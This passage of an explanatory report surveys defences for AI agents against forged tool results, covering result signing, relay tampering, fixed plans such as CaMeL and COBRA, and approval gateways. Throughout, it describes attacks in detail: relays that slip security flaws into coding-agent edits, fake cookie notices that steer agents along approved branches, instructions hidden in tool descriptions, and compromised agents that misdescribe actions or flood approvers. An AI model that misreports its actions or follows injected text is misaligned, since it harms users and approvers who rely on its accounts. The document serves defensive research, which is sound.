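Someone may also have used this attack without getting caught. A forged result looks like a genuine one in the agent's log, and CrowdStrike notes that security teams are still working out what normal agent activity looks like. The lack of reports is therefore decent evidence that the attack isn't widespread, but much weaker evidence that nobody has used it against a few carefully chosen targets.

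## Signing tool results and verifying their source

A forged tool result can pass as genuine because nothing in it depends on who wrote it. A digital signature does depend on the sender, who computes it from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. Whether this would help the bookkeeper depends mostly on which program holds the secret key and which program checks the signature.

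### What transport encryption protects

Most internet traffic uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind web addresses that start with "https". TLS protects a connection between two programs. Outsiders can't read the data or change it unnoticed, and the program that connects can verify the identity of the one that answers. But TLS adds nothing to the data that a third program could check later.

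TLS protection therefore ends at every relay, which is any program that receives the data and passes it on. Suppose the paper supplier's server sends an invoice for $1,200 to a gateway at the bookkeeper's firm, and the gateway forwards it to the agent. The first TLS connection ensures that the gateway receives the correct amount. The gateway decrypts the invoice to handle it, so it can change the amount to $2,100 without breaking any encryption, and the second connection then delivers the altered invoice intact. Tool servers on the user's own machine often exchange messages through plain input and output streams, without TLS.

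Email has the same problem, because messages pass through several mail servers. Under a standard called DKIM, the sender's mail system signs each message and the recipient's system checks the signature, so a server in between can't alter the signed parts unnoticed.

### What MCP requires and what the NSA recommends

The tool requirements in the July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification don't mention signatures. The specification says that clients "should" validate tool results before passing them to the model, and should compare structured results with the tool's schema if it has one.

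The same specification lets servers mark call parameters for the client to copy into the request's headers, where proxies can read them for routing. It is evidently designed with relays between client and server in mind.

The US National Security Agency goes further. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, points out that the protocol relies on transport encryption but can't enforce it, and has no means of its own to detect an altered message. It recommends that developers:

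- sign sensitive messages inside the message itself, with an expiry time and protection against replayed copies
- log every tool call, with a hash of the result where feasible
- treat every tool's output as untrusted, even when it comes from a component they have already vetted

The NSA also prefers local tool servers for private data. This reduces leaks, but it puts the server within reach of a same-user process.

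The guidance doesn't specify a format for the signatures. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025), a study of cryptographic mistakes in MCP software, notes that many developers add their own.

 

Home-made signing schemes rarely work with one another, and each one can introduce new mistakes. Many servers lack even simpler protections such as authentication. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) cites a scan of 518 MCP servers in which 41% had none.

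### How to sign a result

MCPS is a proposal to sign every MCP message. Suppose the supplier runs a tool server that uses MCPS, and the agent asks for the latest invoice in request number 3.

1. The server writes the result, including the number 3 and the amount of $1,200.
2. It converts the result to a fixed form. Two programs can write the same data differently, for example "1" and "1.0", and a signature over one version would fail on the other. The fixed form puts the fields in a set order, removes optional spaces and allows only one way to write each number.
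3. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the result. If anyone changes $1,200 to $2,100, the hash no longer matches.
4. It adds the time, the identifier of its certificate, and a nonce, which is a random value that it uses only once. The certificate links the server's public key to the supplier's web address.
5. It signs the hash together with these three items and attaches the signature to the result.
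6. The client rejects the result if it is more than five minutes old, with a minute's allowance for inaccurate clocks, or if it has seen the nonce before.
7. The client checks that the certificate is valid and belongs to the supplier.
8. The client computes the hash again from the result it received and checks the signature with the supplier's public key.

In symbols, the server computes

$$h = \text{SHA-256}(\text{JCS}(m)), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(h, n, t, p)$$

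where $m$ is the result, JCS is the conversion to the fixed form, and SHA-256 is the hash function. The signature $\sigma$ uses the secret key $sk$ and covers the hash $h$, the nonce $n$, the time $t$ and the certificate's identifier $p$.

Without a signed nonce and timestamp, an attacker could record a signed bank balance of $40,000 on Monday and replay it on Friday, when the account is empty. The signature covers the whole result, so deleting a line from a purchase order invalidates it, just as adding one does.

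The request number gives weaker protection. MCPS signs the number but not the content of the request, and numbers can repeat between sessions. An attacker could hold back the signed answer to request 3 in one session and deliver it as the answer to request 3 in another, if both sessions reach the same server within a few minutes. Signing a hash of the request along with the answer would prevent this.

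An attacker can also remove the signature. MCPS still works with software that doesn't sign, so the client needs to know in advance that a particular server always signs. To establish this, MCPS has both sides sign a record of what they agreed to when they connected. This step may need a redesign because the July 2026 version of MCP has no protocol-level sessions.

*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes a simpler approach, AttestMCP. Once a server has presented valid credentials, the client remembers this and warns the user if they are later missing. This doesn't protect the first connection.

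MCPS has no official standing. It is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and the March 2026 draft was set to expire on 14 September.

### Signatures on definitions, calls and servers

Several proposals for MCP sign something other than the result, and these signatures wouldn't expose a false invoice.

MCPS can also sign a tool's definition, meaning its name, description and expected inputs. The client stores a hash of the definition and checks it at each connection, so it can detect when a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it.

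In AttestMCP, the agent's call carries a signature covering the session, the tool and a hash of the arguments (Maloyan, 2026, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*). Signing takes less than 0.1 milliseconds and prevents a compromised server from faking a call in the client's name. The published algorithm does not sign the result.

Maloyan also acknowledges that signing wouldn't stop a payment call prompted by a false invoice, because the call comes from the real client and gets a valid signature. The main protection against such calls is a table of permitted actions, which the client fixes before the agent reads any outside data. AttestMCP, the table and several other defences together reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4% across 847 scenarios, but this result doesn't show how much signing contributed.

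*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) uses signatures to decide whether an AI application should use a server at all. The server publishes a signed statement of the sensitivity of the data it may handle. The application verifies the statement before the first tool call, and then allows only the tools on an allowlist for that server. Metere states that this doesn't check the content sent over the connection. The design also assumes that the user's machine is trustworthy, so it doesn't cover an attacker who already has access to that machine.

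| What someone signs | Who signs it | What a valid signature shows | Proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission to use a server | A party the application trusts | The server may handle data of a given sensitivity | Attested admission |
| A tool's definition | The tool's author | The description and inputs are the author's | MCPS |
| The agent's call | The client | The client sent this call with these arguments | AttestMCP |
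| The tool's result | The tool server | The server returned this data | MCPS |

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) combines signatures with access limits, tracking of sensitive data and checks while the agent runs. By their count, none of 12 existing defences covers more than 34% of the attacks on their list, while the combination would cover 91%. They calculated these figures by analysis and did not test the combination against attacks.

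### Tampering between the agent and the model

Nobody appears to have measured how well signed tool results stop a live attack. The closest experiments concern the API routers described earlier, which relay messages between the agent and the model.

In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a relay between a model and a coding agent that had to fix real bugs in Django, a widely used web framework. The relay changed one edit in the model's reply to put a security flaw in the fix. The researchers then ran the project's public tests, which a developer would see, and a hidden security test.

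The altered code failed the hidden security test in 69.0% of cases, compared with 10.5% without tampering. It passed the public tests in 51.7% of cases, compared with about 60% without tampering. Luo and colleagues write that the public tests still passed in the 69.0% of cases with a security failure, but by their own figures, a public test also failed in at least a quarter of those cases, which could have alerted the developer.

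The effect was clearer on standalone programming problems, where 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. In a demonstration with Claude Code, the relay replaced one function name, which reopened a cross-site scripting flaw. All the tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix.

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents with 400 malicious samples and found much the same. Without extra protection, none of the agents stopped any of the attacks. A list of permitted commands and a review by a second model both helped, but neither was enough.

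The best content filter caught only 30% of the altered replies to the programming problems and 9% of those in the Django tests. The altered code was hard to detect because it was valid and looked ordinary.

### How sign-c protects the model's reply

Luo and colleagues propose a defence called sign-c. A gateway at the model's provider signs each tool call the model outputs, and a small program beside the agent verifies the signature before the agent acts. A relay between the provider and the agent can still read the messages and choose where to send them, but it can't change a tool call without invalidating the signature.

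The signature covers only the tool calls and the reason the model stopped, in a fixed form, because honest relays often reorder fields or change spacing. It also covers a hash of the agent's request, which prevents a relay from reusing an old reply. The program beside the agent comes with the provider's public key and a rule that replies must be signed, so a relay can't bypass the check by removing the signature.

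In the tests, sign-c rejected all 411 altered replies from the two coding experiments and accepted all 694 genuine replies from a separate test. It added about 3 milliseconds (0.0167%) to a typical 17.8-second wait for the model. The researchers ran the signing gateway themselves and didn't test replies that a relay had converted from one provider's format to another's.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic already signs Claude's reasoning and that Google signs parts of Gemini's replies, including tool calls. Each company can use these signatures to check its own data when an agent sends it back, but the agent can't use them to check that a reply came from the company. Sign-c would add that check.

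### What would carry over to tool results

The attacker replaces the tool result before the model answers, so a signature on the model's reply would only confirm that the model output a payment of $2,100.

Much of sign-c's design would still be useful for tool results, which also need a signature that passes through relays, a fixed form, a link to the request, and a client that refuses unsigned data. The program beside the agent already signs outgoing requests to the model, which contain the tool results. This should expose a relay that alters a result between the agent and the model, but it can't detect changes made before the result reached the agent.

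Tool results are harder to sign for other reasons too. A few providers supply most of the leading models, while thousands of tool servers would each need a key. sign-c can also leave the model's prose unsigned, because only the tool calls lead to actions. But any word or number in an invoice or email may matter, so the signature on a tool result has to cover everything. The relative delay would also be greater. Three milliseconds is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer, but it would slow a tool that responds in 50 milliseconds by about 6%.

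Web pages are harder to verify. The supplier's website normally doesn't sign its pages, and even if it did, the signature wouldn't match the text the agent receives, which a browser extension has usually extracted from the page. For browser tools, the extension would have to sign the result itself, on the user's machine.

### Three attackers

An attacker on a relay is the easiest to stop. ToolJack worked partly because the bridge accepted unsigned results. If Anthropic's extension had signed them with a key the attacker didn't have, and Claude Desktop had checked the signatures, McHugh's invented tabs would have failed the check. The attacker could still block genuine results, leaving the agent with no response from the tool. Error messages need signatures too, or the attacker could forge one to steer the agent away from the real source.

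An attacker who changes the data before it is signed gets a valid signature on the altered data. For example, a malicious extension can edit the amount on the supplier's page, and the agent's extension then reads $2,100 and signs it. Signing later gives an attacker more chances to do this. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent runtime signs a record of each tool's input and output. This is a good way to catch false claims of tool use in a model's output, because the model has no access to the key. But the runtime also signs a record of any forged result that reaches it.

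An attacker who can use the signing key can sign anything. If the extension's key is in a file or in ordinary memory, a process running as the same user may be able to copy it. Storing the key in the computer's security hardware prevents copying, but the process may still be able to use the hardware to sign data, as with device-bound sessions. Sharif lists a compromised key among the threats that MCPS doesn't cover.

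An attacker who can modify the agent runtime may not need the signing key, because they could remove the signature check or replace the supplier's public key with their own.

| What the attacker can do | If the agent's extension signs | If the supplier's server signs the invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alter results on a relay or bridge | The check fails | The check fails |
| Edit the page before the extension reads it | The check passes with false data | The page no longer matters |
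| Use the extension's key | The check passes with false data | The check fails |
| Change the program that verifies | The attacker can skip the check | The attacker can skip the check, unless it runs on another machine |

In the strongest arrangement, the supplier's server signs the invoice and the AI company's servers verify it before the model reads it, so the bookkeeper's computer only passes it along. An attacker who controlled that computer could still change her request to the agent, but couldn't forge the supplier's invoice. A supplier like a small paper company is unlikely to run a server that signs invoices, unless its accounting software signs them automatically.

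### Valid signatures on false or harmful data

A signature shows where data came from, not whether it is true. If a stranger posts false bank details in a comment on a supplier's portal, the portal's signature covers the comment too.

Signed software has the same limit. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed tool for reading scanned documents. The tool read the documents as expected, but it also kept data from earlier calls and hid it in later requests to a permitted website. A recent defence from Meta blocked a direct attempt to send data elsewhere, but did not stop this leak in any trial. The tool leaked data rather than returning false data, but the publisher's signature would have been just as valid on code that changed invoice amounts.

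Ordinary software has to check signatures because a model can't reliably do the cryptography by reading the text. The software then has to either withhold a result that fails the check or label it in a way that the text can't imitate, since an attacker can write "signature verified" in a forged page. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) separates verified tool output from untrusted tool text, and its software provides no way to sign the untrusted text.

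### Why screenshots are hard to sign

Signing the bytes of an image is no harder than signing text. The difficulty is making the signature useful.

Agent software often shrinks or compresses a screenshot before sending it to the model, and either step changes the bytes and breaks the signature. Text can be put into a standard form that preserves its meaning, but an image at different sizes has no equivalent form. The software could sign the image after shrinking it, but that gives an attacker more time to alter the image before it is signed.

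Even a signature from the operating system, made as soon as it captures the display, would only confirm what was on the screen. If a malicious program draws a false "Hold" button over the real "Pay" button, the signature would still be valid because the false button was on the screen. A signed list of which program drew each window would help more, because the agent could check whether the button belongs to the accounting program.

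A signature also can't keep the screen from changing between the screenshot and the click.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area of memory that even the computer's operating system can't read or change. An enclave can protect a signing key and let a remote user check which program is running inside it.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes AEGIS, a system that uses an enclave to secure a model relay. The processor computes a hash of the program in the enclave and signs it with a key that traces back to the hardware's manufacturer. The user's software compares the hash with that of a trusted version and sends data only if they match. The encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, so the relay's owner can't read or alter the messages.

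All four types of attack tested worked on an ordinary relay and failed against AEGIS, which added about 6 milliseconds per request. Unlike sign-c, AEGIS doesn't need the AI company's cooperation.

The hardware confirms which program is running, but not that the program is safe, so someone still has to inspect the code. AEGIS keeps the critical part to 851 lines for this reason. In a small trial, one coding agent found eight of the ten rule violations that the researchers had planted in the code, and another found all ten. AEGIS doesn't protect against an attacker who learns secrets by physically measuring the processor or observing its side effects. Enclaves that store data need a further defence, because the machine's owner could restore an older copy of the data.

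An enclave would help less on the bookkeeper's own computer. It could keep a same-user process from copying the extension's key, but the browser and the display would still be outside it, so a malicious extension could change the page before the enclave received it. AEGIS also relies on software on the user's machine to check the hash, so a program that can replace that software can get any relay accepted.

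## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Detection and signatures will both miss some false data, so a firm also needs to know how much damage an agent can do once it accepts a false invoice. The damage depends on what the agent decides after reading the invoice and which of its actions another system can block.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

In the usual agent loop, the model chooses each action after reading the results of earlier ones, so hostile text in an invoice it reads can affect every later step. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between a planner model that reads only the user's request and a reader model that handles outside data and can't call tools.

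CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this idea. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planner turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software, the interpreter, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the bookkeeper's request, the program might look like this:

```
invoice = latest invoice from the supplier's portal
amount  = reader(invoice, "amount due")
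account = reader(invoice, "account number")
pay(account, amount)
```

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the invoice telling the agent to email the firm's accounts to a stranger. The reader may follow that line, but it can only return a wrong amount or account number. The program has no email step, and the injected line can't add one because the planner never reads the invoice. A formal analysis in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also finds that an injection can't add a call but can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

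A plan can also include branches, such as paying the invoice if the amount matches the purchase order and asking the bookkeeper otherwise. Outside data can then select a branch but can't create one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends this to teams of agents, where a tool result may determine which of two requests another agent receives, as long as the plan already contains both. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a stricter option in which no tool result returns to the model, but such an agent couldn't read an invoice.

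The planner still has to read the descriptions of the available tools before it writes the plan. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. In its example, the description of a backup tool contains an instruction to email the user's account details before a bank transfer. The attack can work even if the agent never uses the backup tool. The paper's defence separates tools that seem to be influenced in this way from the rest and plans with each group separately. It made successful attacks very rare but used about 50% more tokens, and the main tests ran on GPT-4o, which is now old.

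A program that can change the bookkeeper's request before the planner reads it controls the plan too.

### A false account number in an approved step

The plan above pays whatever account number the reader returns. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a similar case where a user asks an agent to save an invoice's details on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. The steps are correct, but the account belongs to the attacker. If the false number came from a program on the user's machine, the agent could still pay the attacker after the program had been removed.

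A better plan takes the account number from somewhere the attacker can't write, such as the bank's own list of approved payees. Suppose the real bill is for $1,200:

| What the attacker changes | Fixed plan | Fixed plan and approved payees | Fixed plan, approved payees and a $1,500 limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds an order to email the accounts | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Replaces the account number | Attacker gets the money | Blocked | Blocked |
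| Raises the amount to $2,100 | Supplier gets too much | Supplier gets too much | Blocked |
| Raises the amount to $1,450 | Supplier gets too much | Supplier gets too much | Supplier gets too much |

CaMeL can restrict where the account number comes from. Its interpreter tags each value with its source and permitted readers, then checks the tags before each tool call. A firm could use this to block any payment to an account number that came from an invoice.

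But a tag is only as reliable as the tool that supplied the data. If a malicious program answers in place of the bank's tool, the interpreter will tag the false account number as coming from the bank. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare 11 defences and find that none covers every part of the problem. They give CaMeL full marks for keeping outside instructions out of the plan and for controlling where data goes, but none for handling untrustworthy tools, because it assumes that tools can be trusted. Signed tool results would help here.

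### Planning for an unseen screen

Normally, an agent that operates a screen looks at it before every click. A planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for everything the agent might find there, such as a closed browser or a cookie notice over the page.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write all these branches in advance. As the plan runs, a vision model describes the screen. Another model call compares the description with a condition from the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter takes the matching branch. The vision model also supplies the positions for clicks.

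These plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 tool calls for tasks where the agent used named tools such as "send email". About half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran.

### Steering an agent between approved branches

Foerster and colleagues also found an attack on their own design. In this attack, which they call branch steering, the attacker alters what the vision model sees so that the agent takes a harmful path that the plan already allows.

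Most plans for web tasks include a step to find and close a cookie notice. Researchers drew a false cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to a site they had chosen. They then tested two checks against different versions of the attack. The first, which compared the vision model's answer with the page's structure, caught 6 of 10 attempts but also stopped 4 of 17 harmless tasks. The second, which added another vision model, caught 5 of 10 attempts and stopped 3 of 17 harmless tasks. The checks stopped harmless tasks mostly because they mistook real cookie notices for false ones.

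Stealing money this way is harder because the user's plan must already include a transfer and the agent must be logged in to the bank. The attacker must also falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the recipient and the position of the "Confirm" button. These are serious obstacles for someone who controls only an advertisement, but a program that replaces every screenshot could wait for a payment task and falsify all the answers.

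Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, measured the problem with a benchmark of 101 tasks. In the 74 cases they could also run on existing agents, the attacks worked 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against the design by Foerster and colleagues. A fixed plan therefore barely helped against attacks aimed at its approved steps. Most of the attacks meant to add an action outside the plan also worked, which a fixed plan should make impossible. They may have reached the same harmful result through steps already in the plan.

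Their defence, COBRA, gives each branch its own limits before the agent reads any outside data. The limits can cover which sites the agent may contact, which operations it may perform there and which values it may send. Software outside the model checks every web request and tool call against them. This works even though a click specifies only a point on the screen. If the agent means to click "Hold" but hits "Pay", COBRA can block the resulting payment request to the accounting site.

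COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the benchmark and kept 97% of the earlier design's success on harmless tasks. It still has several gaps:

- It needs a list of a site's operations to tell a payment from a comment. In a test without such lists, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site worked.
- It can't limit a total that appears only on the screen. Some checkout requests contain item numbers but no price.
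- It doesn't check whether a branch condition is true. If a forged invoice and a forged purchase order both show $2,100, the agent takes the "pay" branch, and only a limit on the amount would stop it.
- The planner can write the wrong limits. In a check of 30 cases, it made one set too strict and one too loose.

When a plan needs a sensitive value that no trusted source provides, COBRA is supposed to ask the user for it, and it did so in 20 of 22 cases. In a follow-up with 11 tasks, the agent completed 10 when the user supplied the value. When the user instead told it to use the record on file, it completed none, though it stopped safely each time. This would frustrate a bookkeeper who wants the agent to use the number on an invoice.

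### What a fixed plan costs

Fixed plans make agents less useful, but published figures can be hard to compare. Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Given up to five attempts at each task, it completed 62 of the 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed on its own. On the first attempt, it completed 31, or 28%. Claude probably wouldn't have repeated all 109 successes either, so the comparison somewhat overstates the loss.

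They also report an improvement of up to 19% for small open models, but those models had three attempts with a plan and only one without. When given one attempt in each condition, UI-TARS, a small vision model, completed 51 tasks with a plan and 60 without.

| Test | Without the protection | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foerster and colleagues, UI-TARS, one attempt | 17.7% | 15.0% |
| COBRA, Claude Sonnet 5, up to five attempts | 51.0% | 38.8% |
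| COBRA, Kimi K2.5, up to five attempts | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| SPA, fixed plan without and with checks on outside data | 53.0% | 29.0% |

The figures are the share of tasks completed. The SPA result comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated services such as email and banking. SPA's checks reject a plan if untrusted data would affect an important action. They reduced the attack success rate to zero but also ruled out many ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, which usually requires acting on outside data.

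Better planners recover some of the loss. COBRA completed 36.8% of tasks with GPT-5 as the planner and UI-TARS reading the screen, compared with 23.5% for UI-TARS alone. All of these models now have stronger successors, which may write better plans.

The design by Foerster and colleagues also used 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, or 6.6 times as many with both extra checks against branch steering.

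### Restrictions outside the model

A firm can also restrict an agent without changing how it plans. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes a guard in the browser that allows requests only to sites listed for the current task. For read-only tasks, the guard also blocks requests that change data, so an agent asked to summarise an invoice can't pay it. This helps less when the task is to pay the invoice. The full system, which has two other layers, let through less than 1% of 1,000 test attacks. But Lan and Kaul assume that the attacker can't run programs on the user's machine. A program running under the user's account might be able to modify the guard.

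Broad permissions also leave agents open to attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a planted instruction can still make an isolated agent leak private data in an ordinary-looking message if the agent is allowed to send email.

Spending limits work best when the bank enforces them, because a process running under the bookkeeper's user account could edit a limit stored on their computer, as Hand did with stored site approvals. The limit should also apply to the total of several payments. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, simulated an attacker who split a large payment into small ones. The attack always succeeded without a limit on the total and never succeeded with one.

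The default limit requires new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes. An attacker who stayed just below it could still move nearly $1,200 an hour, if nothing else about the payments triggered a check. The paper supplier's account therefore also needs a monthly limit, based on its past bills.

Running the agent under a separate user account would keep an ordinary program in the bookkeeper's account from reading the agent's memory or replacing its bridge. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, adds another barrier. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends running a fixed plan in an isolated environment, which also protects the rest of the computer from the agent.

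However, if the virtual machine runs under the bookkeeper's own account, malware in that account may be able to change the machine's files or draw over its window. Using a virtual machine would also cut the agent off from the bookkeeper's logged-in browser, so someone would have to set up separate logins and copy files across. Nobody appears to have measured how well this separation protects against false tool results, or how many tasks it stops the agent from completing.

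Preamble recommends tying an agent's login to one device, as Chrome's device-bound sessions do. This wouldn't fully protect the office browser from the infected home laptop, because malware could still connect from the laptop itself. The bridge would also need to pair each agent with a particular browser and refuse other devices.

Preamble also advises companies to watch for unexpected programs reading the stored logins of AI applications. This could catch the theft at the start of the ToolJack attack, if someone responded quickly enough. It wouldn't catch a program like Hand's, which used the local channel without stealing a login. Preamble hasn't tested either recommendation.

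| Restriction | What it can stop | What it doesn't stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed plan | Text on a page, or in a forged result, that tries to add an action | False values in approved steps, or a process that can change the plan |
| Approved payees and spending limits at the bank | Payments to new accounts or above the limit, from any foothold | An inflated bill from an approved supplier, within the limit |
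| Separate user account or virtual machine | An ordinary process in the bookkeeper's account | Malware with administrator rights, or a malicious extension in the agent's own browser |
| Device-bound login | Use of a stolen token on another computer | A process that stays on the same computer |
| Monitoring of stored logins | Malware that steals a login, if someone responds in time | A malicious extension, or a process that doesn't need the login |

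### Showing a person the real action

Many agents ask for approval before they do something important. This helps only if the person sees what will actually happen. The agent often writes the request itself, and a deceived agent may describe the action incorrectly.

Kodathala and colleagues tested an alternative in which a gateway on a separate machine writes the approval request directly from the tool call. In simulated attacks where the agent lied about its action, about half succeeded when the approver saw the agent's description, and about 3% when the approver saw the gateway's. Fifteen language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks with the agent's description and 98% with the gateway's. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. No people took part, so these figures don't show how often a bookkeeper would notice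 an attack.

The approval also has to apply to one exact action. Kodathala and colleagues found that the action could change after approval in four of the eight agent runtimes where they could test this. European payment rules address this for remote payments by tying each approval code to the amount and the payee, so changing either one invalidates the code.

In their experiments, asking for approval on a phone worked no better than showing an accurate request on the agent's own machine. But they never compromised that machine's display, so the result doesn't show that the two are equally safe against an attacker who can already run code there. A malicious process running under the same user account can draw a false window over the request, as in Xu's tests, or try to click "Approve" itself, but it can't do either on the bookkeeper's phone.

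The text on the phone still has to come from a trustworthy source. If the agent writes the message, it will repeat the agent's mistake. A passkey lets the phone sign an approval, but it doesn't solve this because the user relies on the web page to show what the phone is signing. For a payment, the bank should supply the payee, the account number and the amount.

Frequent approval requests can wear people down. In ordinary use, the gateway averaged about 0.75 requests per task. When a compromised agent flooded a simulated person with requests, it succeeded about half the time, even with limits on how often it could ask. In another simulation, requiring approval only for payment amounts and new payees was about as safe as requiring it for everything, though this result depends on assumptions about how quickly people tire.

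A firm could therefore require phone approval only for new payees, changed account numbers and unusually large payments. This would make it much harder for a deceived agent to send the bookkeeper's $1,200 to a stranger. To catch a false bill for $2,100 from the usual supplier, she would still need the supplier's own copy of the bill on her phone.
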